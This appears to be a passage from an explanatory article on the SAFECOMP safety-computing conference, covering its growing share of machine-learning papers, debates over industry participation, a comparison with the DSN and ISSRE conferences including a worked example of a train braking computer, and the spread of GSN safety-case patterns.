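By then machine learning had reached the main conference too. Two of the 20 papers in SAFECOMP 2018's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) were about it. One was about setting validation targets for a machine-learning function in automated driving, and the other was about detecting errors in the chips that run neural networks. Judging by titles, the count rose to four of 15 in 2025 and 11 of 23 in 2026. The 2026 count includes one paper from the AI session whose title doesn't mention machine learning.

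Three of those 11 were in the session "Safety of AI-Based Systems", and the other eight were spread across the programme, among papers on risk assessment, timing and testing. Some used AI as a tool rather than trying to make it safe. Daniel Hillen and colleagues used generative AI to extract requirements from safety standards, and Loui Al Sardy and colleagues used machine learning to decide which tests to run first after a change to the code.

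The other 12 papers were on topics that would have been familiar in the 1990s, such as fault diagnosis, secure connection of industrial devices and coding rules. Three of the eight workshops had AI in their names.

The techniques were rare before then, but in 1993 L. Mé of Supélec, a French engineering school, used genetic algorithms to search security logs for signs of an attack. These algorithms start with a set of guesses and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones.

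### Industry and academia

Redmill moderated a panel in Poznań on how to transfer technology between universities and companies. One speaker, J.-P. Banâtre of the French research institute Inria, described its spin-off companies. Fifteen years later, the programme committee argued about whether companies wanted to come to SAFECOMP.

In 2008 the committee discussed why SAFECOMP had so few contributions from industry, according to a 2016 message by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin. Alberto Pasquini, of the firm Deep Blue, suggested that people in industry saw SAFECOMP as an academic conference and thought it irrelevant to them. Ladkin wrote that this caused "uproar from the academics". Jens Braband, who worked in both industry and academia, agreed with Pasquini. Ladkin went through the lists of past papers and found that most came from universities and similar research laboratories.

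Others on the committee said that SAFECOMP had asked for industrial papers, but those it received were generally not of a "very high" intellectual standard. Ladkin and Braband replied that companies worry about their intellectual property and that their lawyers have a say in what they publish. They thought reviewers shouldn't necessarily judge such papers by the same criteria as papers by academics, who can write more freely. This account comes only from Ladkin, and the other side may have had better arguments than the ones he remembered.

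The committee for SASSUR 2016, which had only one member from industry, prompted the message. Ladkin objected that, with few exceptions, academics do not write safety cases for real systems. Bologna agreed, and added that industry's problems had grown faster than the solutions academics offered. He blamed this on academics being rewarded more for citations than for attempting real problems. But he also pointed out that SASSUR was only a workshop.

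The 1993 proceedings list an employer for each of the 64 contributors. Seventeen (27%) worked for companies, consultancies or certification bodies, including Siemens, August Systems and Lloyd's Register, and they wrote or co-wrote ten of the 30 ordinary papers. Three more contributors worked in hospitals, and the rest worked at universities, research institutes and government laboratories.

Ladkin's description therefore already fitted the papers published in 1993. Bologna's account of a decline is harder to check. If academics took over, they had largely done so within 14 years of the conference's founding. The count can't show whether industrial submissions were weak, because it excludes rejected papers.

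The evidence for recent years is less direct, because the Valencia programme lists authors without their employers. Four of its ten session chairs came from companies, but organisers choose the chairs, so this is weak evidence of who writes the papers. The 2018 programme gives affiliations for its committee, and 14 of the 55 people listed, about a quarter, worked for companies. Academics and institute researchers clearly predominated on that committee, as Bologna had said two years earlier.

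The audience is more balanced. KTH reported an even split between academia and industry in 2025. Pasquini's explanation does not fit that split well, at least for Stockholm, although the Scandinavian safety conference may have brought in extra company engineers. People in industry might attend even if they seldom publish there, because they do not need legal approval to listen to talks.

The conference has since changed what it asks for. KTH's *SafeComp 2025* invites industrial contributions and offers two kinds of paper: research papers, which must address a gap in existing research, and practical experience reports or tool descriptions, which must offer new insights and support to practitioners. Both kinds can run to 14 pages, and each paper gets at least three reviewers. SafeComp 2026 (2025) kept the practical category. This is close to what Ladkin and Braband had wanted, provided that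 reviewers apply the separate criteria.

Organisers have also invited more speakers from companies than the paper lists would suggest. A safety specialist from Epiroc, which makes rock drills, gave a keynote in 2018, and the head of a robotics safety centre at Amazon gave one in 2026. Speakers from the self-driving car company Waymo and the engineering group ABB gave workshop keynotes in 2025.

The practical category is also open to academics. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon, wrote the 2018 paper labelled "Practical Experience Report", which compared safety practices in the car industry with accepted principles. In 2026 the one paper with "experience report" in its title described a safeguard for satellite navigation. Its six authors included Stefano Tonetta of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research foundation.

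## How does SAFECOMP compare with DSN and ISSRE?

The two conferences closest to SAFECOMP in subject are the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN) and the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE). DSN is older and larger, and ISSRE concentrates on software. Both place above SAFECOMP in a widely used ranking of computing conferences, although SAFECOMP rejected a slightly larger share of its submissions than DSN did in 2025.

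### Where DSN and ISSRE come from

DSN began as the International Symposium on Fault-Tolerant Computing (FTCS), which first met in Pasadena, California, on 1–3 March 1971, according to DSN. Al Avižienis chaired the symposium and Bill Carter chaired its programme. A fault-tolerant computer keeps giving correct results after one of its parts has failed. Schüller wanted the same from the reactor protection computers of the 1970s, but fault-tolerant computers can also be used where no lives are at risk, such as for keeping a bank's accounts.

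Avižienis also co-founded Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), which began supporting FTCS in 1982. Between 1989 and 1999 the group ran seven conferences of its own, five of them in the United States, according to IFIP WG 10.4. It called them Dependable Computing for Critical Applications (DCCA), a title that would also have suited SAFECOMP. In 2000 the two series merged, and dblp's *2000 International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks* lists the first DSN as "formerly FTCS-30 and DCCA-8". In 2007 DSN went back to numbering its meetings from 1971, so the one in Charlotte, North Carolina, in June 2026 was the 56th.

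SAFECOMP was not part of the merger, but the two communities overlap. Working Group 10.4 helped sponsor SAFECOMP in 1999 and still lists it among the conferences it has supported. Ganesh Pai, of KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center, was listed as a co-chair in DSN's *Industry Track Call For Contributions* for 2026 and sat on SAFECOMP's programme committee the same year. Simon Burton and Magnus Albert also served on both committees.

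ISSRE started in 1990 among people who wanted to measure and predict how often software fails. John Musa, a founding member, had worked for many years at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. His tutorial on the subject was always the best attended, according to the ISSRE steering committee's memorial notice, *John Musa* (2009). Paper titles from the second meeting, in Austin in May 1991, show how much the early conference was about statistics. RankDBLP lists papers on realistic assumptions for reliability models, models for very large industrial systems and predicting reliability with neural networks.

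### The three conferences side by side

| | SAFECOMP | DSN | ISSRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First held | 1979 | 1971, as FTCS | 1990 |
| Main sponsors | EWICS TC7 | An IEEE technical committee and IFIP Working Group 10.4 | IEEE Computer Society |
| Publisher | Springer | IEEE | IEEE |
| Region | Europe, apart from two US editions | Worldwide; 12 of the 27 editions from 2000 to 2026 in the US and 10 in Europe | Worldwide; Japan in 2024, Brazil in 2025 |
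| Format | Single track | Research, industry and other tracks | Parallel sessions |
| Central question | Is the system safe enough to use? | Does the system keep working despite faults and attacks? | How often will the software fail, and how can engineers make it fail less? |
| Submissions, 2025 | 79 | 277 | Unclear |
| Papers accepted, 2025 | 15 (19.0%) | 56 (20.2%) | Unclear |
| ICORE rank, 2026 | B | A | A |

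The acceptance rates for 2025 would have been equal if SAFECOMP had accepted one more paper in Stockholm. SAFECOMP used to be easier to get into. It accepted 21 of 65 submissions (32%) in 2019, according to *SafeComp 2019* (2022), an entry in ConfIDent, a database of academic events. In 2020 it accepted 25%. DSN accepted 21% in 2019 and 16.5% in 2020. SAFECOMP's submission count for 2026 does not seem to be public.

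An acceptance rate can be a poor guide to a conference's standing. According to DSN's *Summary Statistics Since 2000*, the conference accepted 56 papers in both 2000 and 2025, but submissions rose from 131 to 277, so the rate fell from 42.7% to 20.2%. The rate also depends on who submits. A conference with a modest reputation can reject four papers in five if many of its submissions are weak.

### One braking computer, three papers

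Suppose an engineer has built the braking computer for a driverless train. It applies the brakes if the train exceeds the speed limit for that stretch of track. The engineer could write a different paper about it for each conference, because each conference has a different central question. The measurements below are invented.

The SAFECOMP paper would be a safety case. It starts from a claim, for instance that the computer will fail to brake less than once in 100 million hours, which is roughly the strictest level in IEC 61508. The engineer lists what could go wrong. The brakes might not come on at all, might come on late because a sliding wheel gave too low a speed, or might stop the train for no reason in a tunnel full of smoke. For each hazard, the engineer describes the safeguard and gives evidence that it works. A reviewer would probably challenge the list first, because the design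 may have no safeguard against a hazard that nobody thought of.

The DSN paper would be about what happens when a part of the computer breaks. The engineer flips single bits in its memory while it runs, 10,000 times in all. Suppose that 9,000 flips change nothing, the computer's own checks catch 950, and the other 50 produce a wrong output that nothing catches. That is 0.5% of the faults. If faults of this kind occur once in 10,000 hours of service, the rate of uncaught wrong outputs is

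10⁻⁴ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one in two million hours. If every one of them stopped the brakes from working, the computer would fail 50 times too often for the claim in the safety case, and the engineer would have to add better checks or a second computer. This sort of experiment is still current at DSN. DSN's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 includes one by B. Coelho and colleagues on injecting realistic radiation faults into chips that run machine learning. Since DSN covers attacks as well as accidents, the engineer could also test what the computer does when someone forges the speed signal.

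The ISSRE paper would leave the hardware aside and predict failures of the program. During testing, the engineer notes each failure and repairs the mistake that caused it, so failures become rarer. One of the simplest models of this process gives the expected number of failures after *t* hours as

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where *a* is the number that would turn up if testing went on for ever and *b* is how quickly they turn up. The failure rate at that moment is a × b × e^(−bt). Say that the test records fit a = 50 and b = 0.002 per hour. After 1,000 hours the model expects 43 failures to have appeared and 7 to remain, and the program fails about once in 74 hours. After 2,000 hours it fails about once in 550.

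If the engineer extends the curve, it reaches one failure in 100 million hours after about 8,060 hours of testing, or eleven months. That prediction is not reliable enough to justify putting passengers on a train. Under the model, there is less than a 2% chance of seeing another failure after the first 4,000 hours, so the second half of the testing would produce almost no data, and the prediction would depend on the shape of the curve. It also assumes that no repair introduces a new mistake and that the tests resemble real journeys. A telephone exchange can tolerate occasional failures, so the engineer can stop testing it much earlier, while there are still failures to check the prediction against.

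The DSN and ISSRE papers would both give whoever writes the safety case useful evidence. In practice, the conferences' topics overlap. SAFECOMP's 2026 *Call for Papers* includes fault tolerance and testing, and ISSRE's 2026 *Call for Papers* covers safety and security as well as reliability. The engineer might choose SAFECOMP mainly for the audience, since railways come first in its list of industries.

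### What the rank is based on

The ranks in the table come from ICORE, formerly CORE, a list that committees of academics maintain. LIMOS, a French computing laboratory, reproduces the current version in *CORE C 2026*. ICORE defines an A as "excellent" and a B as "good to very good". The top grade, A*, is for an A conference that is also the flagship of its field. SAFECOMP's B is a respectable grade, shared by the International Symposium on Formal Methods and COLING, a long-established conference on computational linguistics.

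The committees combine their own judgement with data, including citations. For example, ICORE's entry for the European Dependable Computing Conference links to citation data and to the h-index in three research fields (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The conference, which Working Group 10.4 also supports, applied for a B ranking in 2023 and stayed unranked.

A conference's rank can also depend on whether it submits its paperwork. In the 2026 round, ICORE required 34 conferences to undergo a review. Six submitted nothing, and the committees moved four of those from A to B on limited data. This may have nothing to do with SAFECOMP's rank, but it is a reason not to treat one letter as a precise measurement. Size might be a bigger concern for SAFECOMP, since ICORE does not add conferences with fewer than ten full research papers a year and SAFECOMP had only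 15 papers in 2025.

The available citation figures do not cover all three conferences on the same basis. ISSRE had published 1,200 papers by 2023, with more than 35,000 citations, or about 29 per paper, according to SSE's *[Conference]* (2023), a page by a research group at the University of Coimbra. Comparing this with a SAFECOMP figure from another database or year would be unfair, because databases count different things and older papers have had more time to be cited.

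### Has SAFECOMP's work reached industry?

SAFECOMP's defenders can reply that the conference was never meant to earn citations. Its organisers in 1999 intended it as a platform for "technology transfer between academia, industry and research institutions", and the 2026 call describes its tradition in much the same way. If a train manufacturer adopts a method presented at SAFECOMP but doesn't write a paper about it, SAFECOMP's citation count doesn't rise.

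This is a fair point about rankings, but it sets SAFECOMP apart less than one might expect. DSN also presents itself as a place where academic and industry leaders exchange ideas. An announcement for ISSRE's Berlin edition on the site of edacentrum, a German organisation for electronic design, describes ISSRE as "almost evenly split" between research and industry. KTH's *SafeComp2025 Highlights* (2025) reports the same split for SAFECOMP's Stockholm edition. All these figures come from organisers promoting their own conferences, and the ISSRE announcement does not make clear whether the split refers to papers or people.

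The conferences differ more clearly in how they publish industrial work. SAFECOMP publishes practical experience reports in the same Springer series as research papers, according to SafeComp's *Proceedings*. DSN puts industry-track papers in a supplemental volume. ISSRE has separate industry sessions, and in ISSRE's *Full Program* for 2025, one of them runs at the same time as two research sessions, so an academic could easily miss it. A company engineer who wants academics to hear and read about a real project probably does best at SAFECOMP, if the reviewers accept the paper.

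It is harder to tell whether ideas also move in the other direction, from SAFECOMP into engineering practice. The best example is probably the work on safety cases by Tim Kelly and John McDermid, computer scientists at the University of York. In the 1990s, safety cases were often long prose documents in which the argument could be hard to find. The York researchers used a diagram, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes at the top, lines lead down to the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence is at the bottom.

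At SAFECOMP in 1997, held in their own city, Kelly and McDermid proposed reusing such arguments by writing down successful ones as patterns, with blanks to fill in and notes on when each pattern applies. Engineers were already copying from old safety cases, but an argument that held for one system might not hold for the next. The braking engineer could take a pattern that splits "the train is acceptably safe" into one claim for each hazard, and fill in the hazards. Their paper for the 1999 conference in Toulouse dealt with keeping a safety case up to date. If the engineer replaces a chip, the old fault-injection results may no longer be valid, and the engineer can follow the lines in the diagram up from those results to find every claim that needs rechecking.

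People from companies and universities published a community standard for GSN in 2011 that includes notation for patterns, which is good evidence that the work spread beyond academia. Only part of this is due to SAFECOMP, since York was developing GSN before 1997 and Kelly also set out the method in a doctoral thesis. McDermid presented "Safety arguments, software and system reliability" at ISSRE in 1991, so SAFECOMP was not the only conference that accepted papers on the subject. It is unclear how many companies use the patterns rather than just drawing the diagrams.

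The SAFECOMP papers cited in IEC 61508 are a second piece of evidence, but the citations do not show that anyone changed a design because of those papers. Showing that would require tracing a method from a SAFECOMP paper into a company's procedures, which are often confidential.

SAFECOMP still publishes work on GSN. Its 2025 proceedings, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, include a paper on SmartGSN, an online tool that partly automates managing GSN diagrams.
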